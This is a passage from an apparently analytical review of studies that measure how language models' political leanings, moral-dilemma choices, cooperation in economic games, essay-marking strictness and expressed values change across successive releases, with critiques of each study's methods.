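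By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the New York Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Just after Grok praised Hitler in early July, its answers swung far to the left, and xAI reversed the swing within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

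The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. At least 21 of the 41 answers (more than half) moved right, and about 14 (a third) moved left. If each of these 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. The difference between topics is more informative, because random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. A single left-right score would partly hide this difference.

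The reporters varied the system prompt, so their test does not show an effect of retraining. It is more informative about cause than most comparisons of releases, because when the same model gives different answers under two system prompts, the prompt is the obvious explanation. Grok's version for businesses, which ran without xAI's political instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This also suggests that the prompts produced much of the slant. But the test added an old prompt to a later model, so if xAI had also changed the weights since May, users in May could have seen different answers.

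### Whether answers narrow across generations

A model's answers may also become more or less varied without their average changing. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues studied this with 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They placed each question in 625 imagined situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers to scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction.

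The researchers plotted each model's answers as points, one for each situation. The points get closer together from GPT-2 to GPT-4o to GPT-5, and from older to newer versions of Qwen and Llama. The researchers conclude that successive generations settle on a narrower set of values.

The paper's table gives less support to this conclusion. It lists how spread out each model's answers are and how far their average is from the average person's values. For comparison, the average distance between people is 0.527.

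| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

GPT-5 has the widest spread of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have much wider spreads, at 0.453 and 0.480. The Qwen models fit the claim better, but their spread falls only slightly, from 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.079 for Qwen3-8B.

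The narrowing in the GPT family therefore seems to depend heavily on GPT-2, a base model from 2019 whose answers may be scattered partly because it failed to do the task. The plots also use UMAP to compress ten dimensions into two, which can distort how spread out a group of points looks.

The spread measures how much a model's answers change with the situation described in the prompt, not the model's steerability. Even a real narrowing could mean either that a model gives steadier advice or that it ignores relevant circumstances.

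The distances from the human average do not fall or rise steadily across the four models. Like Tao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were further from people's than GPT-4o's were, but GPT-5's were about as far away as GPT-4o's. They also found that successive releases in a family had different value profiles, and recommend stating the exact version in any test of values.

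### Political consistency from release to release

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested whether models treat opposing political subjects alike, whereas all the comparisons above measure the positions a model takes. They used 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. Each model was prompted in five ways to describe each subject both favourably and unfavourably.

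For sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 compared the two answers in each pair for uneven rhetoric, such as caveats added to only one side. For helpfulness consistency, it scored each answer separately on how directly it did what the prompt asked. Despite its name, the second measure is an average of helpfulness, so a model that refused both sides equally would score low. The table lists selected releases in order within each company.

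| Model | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 28.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 28.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.8% | 35.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.0% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% | 51.8% |
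| Grok 3 | 78.5% | 30.4% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% | 48.4% |

The scores rise and fall, so a newer version isn't reliably more even-handed than the one before it. OpenAI's average score fell almost 22 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then rose 14 points in GPT-5.5. Most of the fall came from helpfulness, which dropped 36 points, while sentiment consistency dropped 7. GPT-5.2 was mainly less willing to write one-sided descriptions of any kind.

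Claude 3 Opus has the highest sentiment consistency in the table and by far the lowest helpfulness, probably because cautious answers to both sides tend to resemble each other. Sentiment consistency alone is therefore misleading here, because it makes Claude appear to have become much more biased between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1.

Small changes in these scores may not mean much. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.4 points above Grok 4.3 when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but below it with each of three other judges. The kind of prompt mattered even more than the choice of judge. Grok 4.1 Fast's sentiment consistency was 71% on prompts to "argue" a position and 18% on prompts to "tell me" how good or bad something was. The scores also don't show which side a model favoured, so a drop can't be read as a move to the left or right.

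### Why a release comparison rarely identifies a cause

A company may change the training data, training method, model size, refusal policy and system prompt all at once when it releases a new version. A value survey measures the combined effect of these changes. Tao and colleagues had five models, so they could measure four differences between successive releases. Even if only the data, method and size had changed each time, there would be 12 effects to estimate from those four differences.

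The researchers suggest that human feedback, which OpenAI had not used for GPT-3, may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. GPT-4 moved back towards the average, and they suggest that a new rule-based reward model may have offset the bias from human feedback. They write that they can only speculate about later models, whose training OpenAI had not described. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey results would fit many others equally well.

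*"Turning Right"?* has the same difficulty. According to Desmarais, the researchers proposed three possible causes: different training data, the number of interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. Hedrih quotes their conclusion that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". But OpenAI had disclosed little about the training data of any model after GPT-3, so outsiders had no good way to rule that cause out.

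Changes in refusals can also affect which users get an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers. When users pressed it a second time, it answered 56% of those who had presented themselves as strongly liberal and 68% of those who had presented themselves as moderately liberal, far higher shares than for other users. The two releases differed in which users they answered, and a survey that gives the model no information about the user could not detect that difference.

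The date of the test can matter too, even when the product's name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several models in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the scores that Gemini and the Claude models gave to presidential actions differed from their original scores by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. By comparison, these models differed from other models on a single day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The election may have amplified the drift, but it would still be safer to test an old version and its successor on the same several days than to test them a month apart.

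Developers can make the cause of a shift easier to identify by disclosing more. Suppose a model's average answer about abortion rises from 5 to 7 after an update that changed both the weights and the system prompt. If the developer publishes both prompts and lets researchers set their own, researchers can test the new weights with the old prompt. An average of 5.5 would mean that the new weights added 0.5 and the new prompt added a further 1.5. The split could differ if researchers instead tested the old weights with the new prompt, so ideally they would test all four combinations.

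Such a test requires access to the old version, which often becomes unavailable. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so nobody can ask it new questions or check whether its preference for answering liberals depended on the wording. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-3 with only one wording because it, too, became unavailable, so their comparison of the other four models with GPT-3 will always depend on that wording.

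## Moral dilemmas and cooperation games across versions

A survey may find that a model rates both obeying the law and protecting children as very important, but it won't show which of them decides the model's answer when the two conflict. In a choice experiment, the model must choose between two outcomes that differ in several respects, which researchers vary at random over thousands of cases. From the model's choices, researchers can estimate how much weight it gives each consideration, then repeat the experiment with a new version to see whether the weights have changed.

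### The Moral Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, in which people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned its illustrated scenarios into text. In one scenario, the car in Case 1 drives through a crossing and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

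The scenarios vary nine factors: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are obeying the signal, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. The weight of each factor is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a group's chance of being spared when only that factor changes. Suppose a model spares the pedestrians in 85% of the cases that set them against passengers, and the passengers in the other 15%:

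$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{pedestrians}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{passengers}) = 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$$

An effect of 0 means no overall preference, and −0.70 means a preference for passengers as strong as the preference for pedestrians at 0.70. The other factors vary at random, so the pedestrians are on average no younger or more numerous than the passengers, and age and number cannot explain the result.

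The effects depend on one another. If a model always spared pedestrians over passengers, no other factor could influence its choice in those cases, so a new version that gives more weight to one factor may show smaller effects for the rest. The calculation also leaves out refusals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a clear choice in about 95% of scenarios and the smallest Llama 2 chat model in about 80%, while a larger Llama 2 model almost never made one.

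### Reversals between versions

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) made the largest comparison of versions from this period. They tested 52 models on up to 50,000 scenarios each, though many of the more expensive models received 10,000 or fewer. The table gives some of the largest changes, with approximate human values for comparison.

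| Models compared | Preference | Earlier | Later | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 and later versions | Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, earlier and later versions | Humans over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, snapshots 001 and 002 | Pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
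| Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet | Pedestrians over passengers | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The Haiku and Sonnet updates moved the same preference in opposite directions, even though the same company made both. GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024. Its preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups stayed above 0.9, far stronger than people's.

The relative weights behind GPT-3.5's choices probably changed between versions, though its effects might also have shrunk because later versions answered more at random. Random answers would pull every effect towards zero, but those versions still favoured pedestrians by 0.6, so at most 40% of their answers could have been random. If that were the only change, the preference for humans over pets would have stayed above 0.4, but it fell to 0.2.

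The researchers also calculated each model's distance from people across all nine effects. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. This measure can also miss a reversal because it leaves out direction. On the pedestrian question, Gemini 1.5 Flash moved from 0.8 on one side of people's position to 0.6 on the other, a change of 1.4 that reduced the distance by only 0.2.

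A newer study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), covers 75 model configurations, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Larger models' preferences were closer to people's, with the distance falling by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. Release date made no detectable difference once size was taken into account. That is evidence against a steady movement towards human preferences, at least over those two years. Updates could still change preferences, because reversals in opposite directions, like those of Haiku and Sonnet, would produce no overall trend.

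### Whether a reversal is a moral change

Google's PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group, with an effect of −0.3, while all the Gemini versions that followed favoured the larger one. This may be because the later models were better at comparing the groups, rather than because they placed more value on saving lives. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller group, it often replied that fewer people would die.

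Refusals can also make models' values look more different than they are. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian (more willing to sacrifice one person to save five) than GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* When asked "Should I pull the lever?" to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and gave no clear answer 69% of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time, about as often as the reasoning models did. Most of the apparent moral difference therefore came from GPT-4o's reluctance to give advice.

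The original claim had more support in a different dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge. When the prompt described the scene in full, the reasoning model o3-mini approved of pushing 71% of the time and GPT-4o never did. With the original prompt, which only named the dilemma, o3-mini approved 2% of the time and refused 86% of the time.

GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original lever question also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, even though the snapshot and prompt stayed the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or serving system, and recommends recording the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each response.

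#### Answer formats and near ties

A model's yes or no may reflect the form of the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models 20 dilemmas and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. One option in each dilemma caused harm or broke a rule for the greater good. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to back that option when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Sonnet 5 was 7 to 12 points more likely to back it when this meant answering "yes". A researcher who only asked "Do you approve?" could therefore have found a large rise in approval from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, even if the two models' moral positions were identical.

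These biases matter most when the model rates the two options almost equally, and in such cases a tiny change can also reverse the choice. Huang had the models rate the acceptability of each option separately, and called the difference between the ratings $\theta$, which runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring the effect of the question's form, the probability of choosing the favoured option is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/s}}$$

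where a small $s$ means that slight differences in rating produce firm choices. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, Huang estimated an $s$ of 0.03. If such a model's $\theta$ fell from 0.05 to −0.05, its probability of choosing the option would drop from 84% to 16%. As an AMCE, that would be a swing from 0.68 to −0.68, almost as large as Gemini 1.5 Flash's reversal, from a change of only 0.1 in the ratings.

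A near tie is a less convincing explanation for Gemini, because the groups in its scenarios also differed in species, number, age and other traits. A slight preference for pedestrians would decide only the cases in which everything else was nearly balanced, which are too few to produce an effect of 0.7. An order effect like those in the surveys is harder to rule out. If the passengers died in Case 2 more often than in Case 1, a version that tended to choose the label "Case 1" would seem to protect passengers.

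If the reversal remains when the researcher presents the cases in both orders, separate ratings of the two outcomes can identify a near tie. A neutral option can too. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, adding one removed GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. The researcher could also increase the number of passengers until each version chooses to save them instead of the pedestrian. A version that saves one pedestrian over one passenger, but not over two, has a much weaker preference than one that still saves the pedestrian over five. All these tests should use the same prompt language, since moral verdicts can change with it.

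The strongest evidence of a changed moral position would be a reversal that also appears in free text. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. Within each model, these decisions closely followed the separate ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free text therefore seems to be a practical check, at least for familiar dilemmas, though it would not identify which part of an update caused the change.

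### Cooperation across generations

In a game, another player responds to the model's choices. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games from economics. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the basic version, each player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect, under neutral labels such as J and F:

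- If both cooperate, each gets 3 points.
- If both defect, each gets 1 point.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The game lasts ten rounds and the players can see all earlier moves, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection.

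The table shows how often models cooperated across the ten games, in order of release within each product line.

| Product line | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
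| Anthropic, Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso describes a decline in cooperation across OpenAI's generations, with a partial recovery in GPT-5.4, and a rise at Google. The decline is clear among OpenAI's small models. Among its larger ones, cooperation fell and then returned almost to its earlier level. Google's rise comes mainly from the Flash line, while its Pro model became less cooperative between versions 3 and 3.1. The larger models played only 56 to 90 cooperation games each, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

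The small and larger models also faced different opponents. Small models played one another as well as fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, while larger models played only the fixed strategies. Most models respond to how their opponent plays, so this difference can affect their cooperation rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 5% after a defection. Its opponents cooperated about 72% of the time. If they had cooperated only half the time and Opus had responded in the same way, it would have cooperated in about 54% of rounds instead of 71.5%. Comparisons within a row of the table are therefore safer than comparisons between small and larger models.

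A model's strategy can also change between versions while its average cooperation rate stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had almost the same overall cooperation rate, but in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, cooperation rose from 32% in the older version to 59% in the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds.

#### What a cooperation rate says about values

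A model that defects may be treating the game as a textbook problem. The prompts described rules and points with no social setting, and defection is the standard game-theoretic solution when both players know which round is the last. GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" in its explanations more often than Opus 4.6 did, and "fairness" much less often. This might reflect a lack of concern for the other player, or only a habit of treating such prompts as mathematics. Affonso planned to test the same payoffs in realistic stories, which could help distinguish these explanations, but did not do so at scale.

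More cooperative models also did not consistently demand a smaller share in bargaining. Cooperation is not always desirable either, since two sellers who cooperate on prices are colluding. Affonso warns that a business moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the study's own figures imply a rise in defection from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. That rise could still matter to a business whose agent negotiates repeatedly with the same supplier, if the behaviour appears outside these games at all.

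### Strictness in marking essays

Marking essays is closer to the work that people give models. How strictly a model marks involves a judgement about what counts as good enough, though it is not a cultural value like those in the surveys. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how the average score changed between versions.

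| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average score fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if they wrote as well as before.

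A check of whether the models ranked essays as people did would probably have missed this. All 12 models' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, however strict the models were. Setting randomness to the minimum moved average scores by no more than 9 points, so randomness was not the explanation. The wording of the marking guide may matter more. Paraphrasing it hardly changed which models were strictest on the Portuguese essays, but it changed the order considerably on a second set of essays in English.

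Sunkavalli proposes having the old and new versions mark the same essays. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Adjusting each version's scores to match human marks on 100 essays removed the false decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on average, but it did not make individual marks reliable. After the same kind of adjustment, Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600, judged by the human scores.

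## Values expressed in real conversations and realistic tasks

Nearly all the tests described so far use prompts that researchers wrote or selected, such as requests to rate abortion from 1 to 10 or decide who dies in a car crash. Few people ask an assistant such things when they want help with a cover letter or an argument with a sister. Anthropic has twice studied the values Claude expresses in ordinary conversations, and its second study compares successive versions of the model.

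### A list of values from real conversations

The first study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. For example, if a user complains about a badly matched role at work and Claude suggests reshaping it, the reply expresses "personal agency". Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and wrote short labels like this one rather than choosing from a fixed list. The study found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies.

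The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, then used a smaller Claude model to remove those that were mainly factual. The results on values come from the remaining 308,210. Some accounts give the study's size as 700,000 conversations and others as about 308,000.

The most common values were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. These rare values include "filial piety", which is much closer than professionalism to what cultural surveys measure.

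The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When a user expressed a value and Claude supported it, Claude expressed the same value in 20% of cases, compared with 1% when it strongly resisted. Two versions of Claude could therefore seem to have different values simply because different people used them.

### Four axes, three models and twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses the earlier list to compare Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It draws on 309,815 new conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. All of them involved subjective tasks. The analysis had four steps:

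1. Researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones.
2. Claude marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
3. The researchers adjusted the results statistically for task, topic and user values.
4. They looked for values that tend to appear together and compressed them into a few axes, much as principal component analysis does for the cultural map.

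The four resulting axes are:

- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigour: encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision.
- Depth or brevity: explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident result.

The table shows each model's average position, in standard deviations from the average conversation, where Anthropic gives a figure. The last column lists the languages nearest the two ends of each axis.

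| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Languages nearest the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 to deference | 0.09 to deference | 0.24 to caution | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
| Warmth or rigour | 0.17 to warmth | 0.10 to rigour | Rigour, no figure | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigour) |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 to brevity | 0.08 to brevity | 0.23 to depth | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
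| Candour or execution | No figure | Execution, no figure | Candour, no figure | Dutch (candour), Indonesian (execution) |

Opus 4.7 is 0.33 standard deviations closer to caution than Opus 4.6, and 0.31 closer to depth. With about 100,000 conversations per model, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small compared with the variation between conversations, as Anthropic acknowledges. If we picked one conversation with each model at random, the one with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious about 59% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models.

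The report's figures appear inconsistent with its statement that Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards rigour. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their positions should average zero. If Sonnet is 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is 0.10 towards rigour, Opus 4.7 should be about 0.07 towards rigour.

The values Claude expressed differed most between languages on two scales, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude joked and affirmed people's ideas more often in Hindi and Arabic, while it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of its quality.

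Each language has equal weight, so English makes up only a twentieth of each model's average, and the averages do not describe what a typical user sees. The design could also show whether the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was the same in every language, but the main report gives results by model and by language separately.

The axes mostly describe how Claude helps and capture little of its positions on religion or the family. A new version could give different advice about divorce without shifting on any axis. The four axes also account for only about 15% of the variation that remains after the statistical adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

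### Adjusting for different users and topics

The adjustments matter because people use different models for different tasks. Suppose two identical models each score 0.6 for caution on medical questions and 0.1 on emails. If medical questions make up 20% of the first model's conversations and 50% of the second's, and the rest are emails, their averages will be 0.20 and 0.35, so the second model will look more cautious. Comparing the models separately on each task removes the difference.

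The method can adjust only for what the labels capture. Of two conversations labelled as medical advice, one might be about a mild cold and the other about a possible heart attack. If people choose Opus 4.7 for their more serious problems, some of its caution could be a response to the seriousness of those problems.

Adjusting for users' values may also remove part of the model's own effect, because those values may partly be a response to Claude. For example, a warm first reply might encourage someone to write about family loyalty later in the conversation. Huang and colleagues note that their method doesn't record whether Claude or the user expressed a value first.

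Anthropic does not trace any of these differences to a training decision. It considers character training, which shapes a model's manner and personality, a likely influence on the differences between models. For differences between languages, it suggests that the amount and type of training data may vary, but says it does not yet know the cause. Anthropic also has not decided how much variation between languages is desirable, and notes that Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of intended values, does not specify this.

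### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, also did the labelling, which could have biased the results. Huang and colleagues addressed a similar objection in the earlier study. They accept that Claude may tend to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it, but argue that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own replies.

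Six human reviewers checked the earlier study's method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They agreed with the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases. However, Claude had already written the labels, and it is easier to agree with an existing label than to come up with the same one independently. The team also did not measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other. Reviewers found it hard to distinguish Claude's values from those expressed in text it wrote at a user's request. For example, if a user asks for a prayer, the text will express religious devotion regardless of how Claude answers questions about religion by default.

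The language comparison could be biased, because the labelling model might label ordinary politeness in Arabic as unusual warmth. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out that some bias remained. Anthropic also notes that the results match the impressions of users and staff, who had noticed that Opus 4.7 hedges more. The Decoder responds that agreement with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check.

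Other researchers can reuse the earlier study's prompts and list of values, but they cannot repeat either study without the conversations. Anthropic has begun to give outsiders limited access through a pilot, described in Anthropic (2026), in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams were free to publish unflattering results, but they saw only summaries, and none repeated the values study. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new model, a design that would also suit a study of value shifts.

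The pilot also showed how easily the labelling can go wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when there is no evidence for an answer. For example, if Claude is asked about a user's attitude to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. Nobody could check this suspicion against the conversations, because the privacy rules prevent even Anthropic's researchers from reading them.

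### Whether survey answers predict advice

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with 55 questions from the World Values Survey, posed both in survey form and as requests for advice. In the advice version, the question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay.

In the survey version, Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and often more extreme than any country's average. In the advice version, Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the replies, placing each on the survey's scale. Most replies (61%) presented several views but leaned towards one, and 30% gave a clear recommendation. Only 3.5% left the matter to the user's own culture or values. Adding "I'm writing to you from Egypt", or the same sentence naming one of 11 other countries, left the position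 unchanged in three quarters of the comparisons with available survey data.

Pourdavood concludes that Claude expresses the same values in its survey answers and its advice. This is plausible for questions about gender and family, where 80% of the advice was a clear recommendation. But Pourdavood does not report the correlation between survey answers and advice, which we would need to judge how well one predicts the other. Converting advice into survey answers is also uncertain. A model could advise the parent to support the son without rating homosexuality as "always justifiable", and so could a person who disapproved of it.

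Refusal rates differ more clearly between the two forms. When Pourdavood sent the survey questions without an instruction to complete a survey, Claude refused 44% of the time, compared with 15% with the instruction. It refused none of the 715 requests for advice. A survey can therefore fail to record a position on a subject that the model readily gives advice about.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared models' advice with people's survey answers. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager's bad decision. The prompts were in English or one of eight other languages, with or without a statement of the user's country. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The researcher then subtracted a country score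 based on a related WVS question:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rating of the advice} - \text{country's survey score}$$

The advice was more individualist than the survey scores by an average of 0.76. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey scores, with a gap of −0.43, and Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

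The country scores make these gaps hard to interpret. According to the paper, each survey scale was converted to run from 1 to 5, but Japan scores exactly 5.00 on divorce and Nigeria exactly 1.00, extremes that national averages hardly ever reach. The scores were probably stretched so that the lowest country fell at 1 and the highest at 5. If so, Japan's 5.00 means only that it was the most accepting country in the comparison. Any advice about divorce rated below 5 would count as too collectivist for Japan, so the reversal may come largely from the scoring.

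The ratings of the advice do not have this problem. They averaged 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan, 3.0 for India and 4.2 for Germany, so the models gave Nigerians slightly more individualist advice than they gave the Japanese. The advice also varied by topic. Adding the gaps back to the country scores gives an average of about 4.3 for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, but 3.1 for an employee who wants to challenge a manager. A single individualism score would poorly predict the advice in at least one of these cases.

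This evidence is limited because the two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575 and the study used only ten dilemmas. The study also did not give the models the survey, so it shows how their advice compares with people's answers but not whether the models' own answers would have predicted that advice.

### The same choice within a different task

People often use models to write, and the values in the text may depend on the type of writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between the same pairs of options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models reasoned briefly about the task before each choice, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

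In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture or was more democratic. The researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of tasks. For Llama-3.3-70B, they differed significantly in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. A preference that stays the same when the prompt is reworded can therefore still change with the task.

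The changes also went in the same direction in all five models. Compared with their own averages, the models favoured countries in the Global South more when writing a video script and countries in the Global North more when given no task. Most value surveys give the model no task, so the answers they collect may not be typical of the model's answers in other settings.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained and an AI avoiding shutdown. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated a value $\mu$ for every outcome, then used the ratio $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$ as the rate at which the model would exchange one outcome for another. The ranking of outcomes hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

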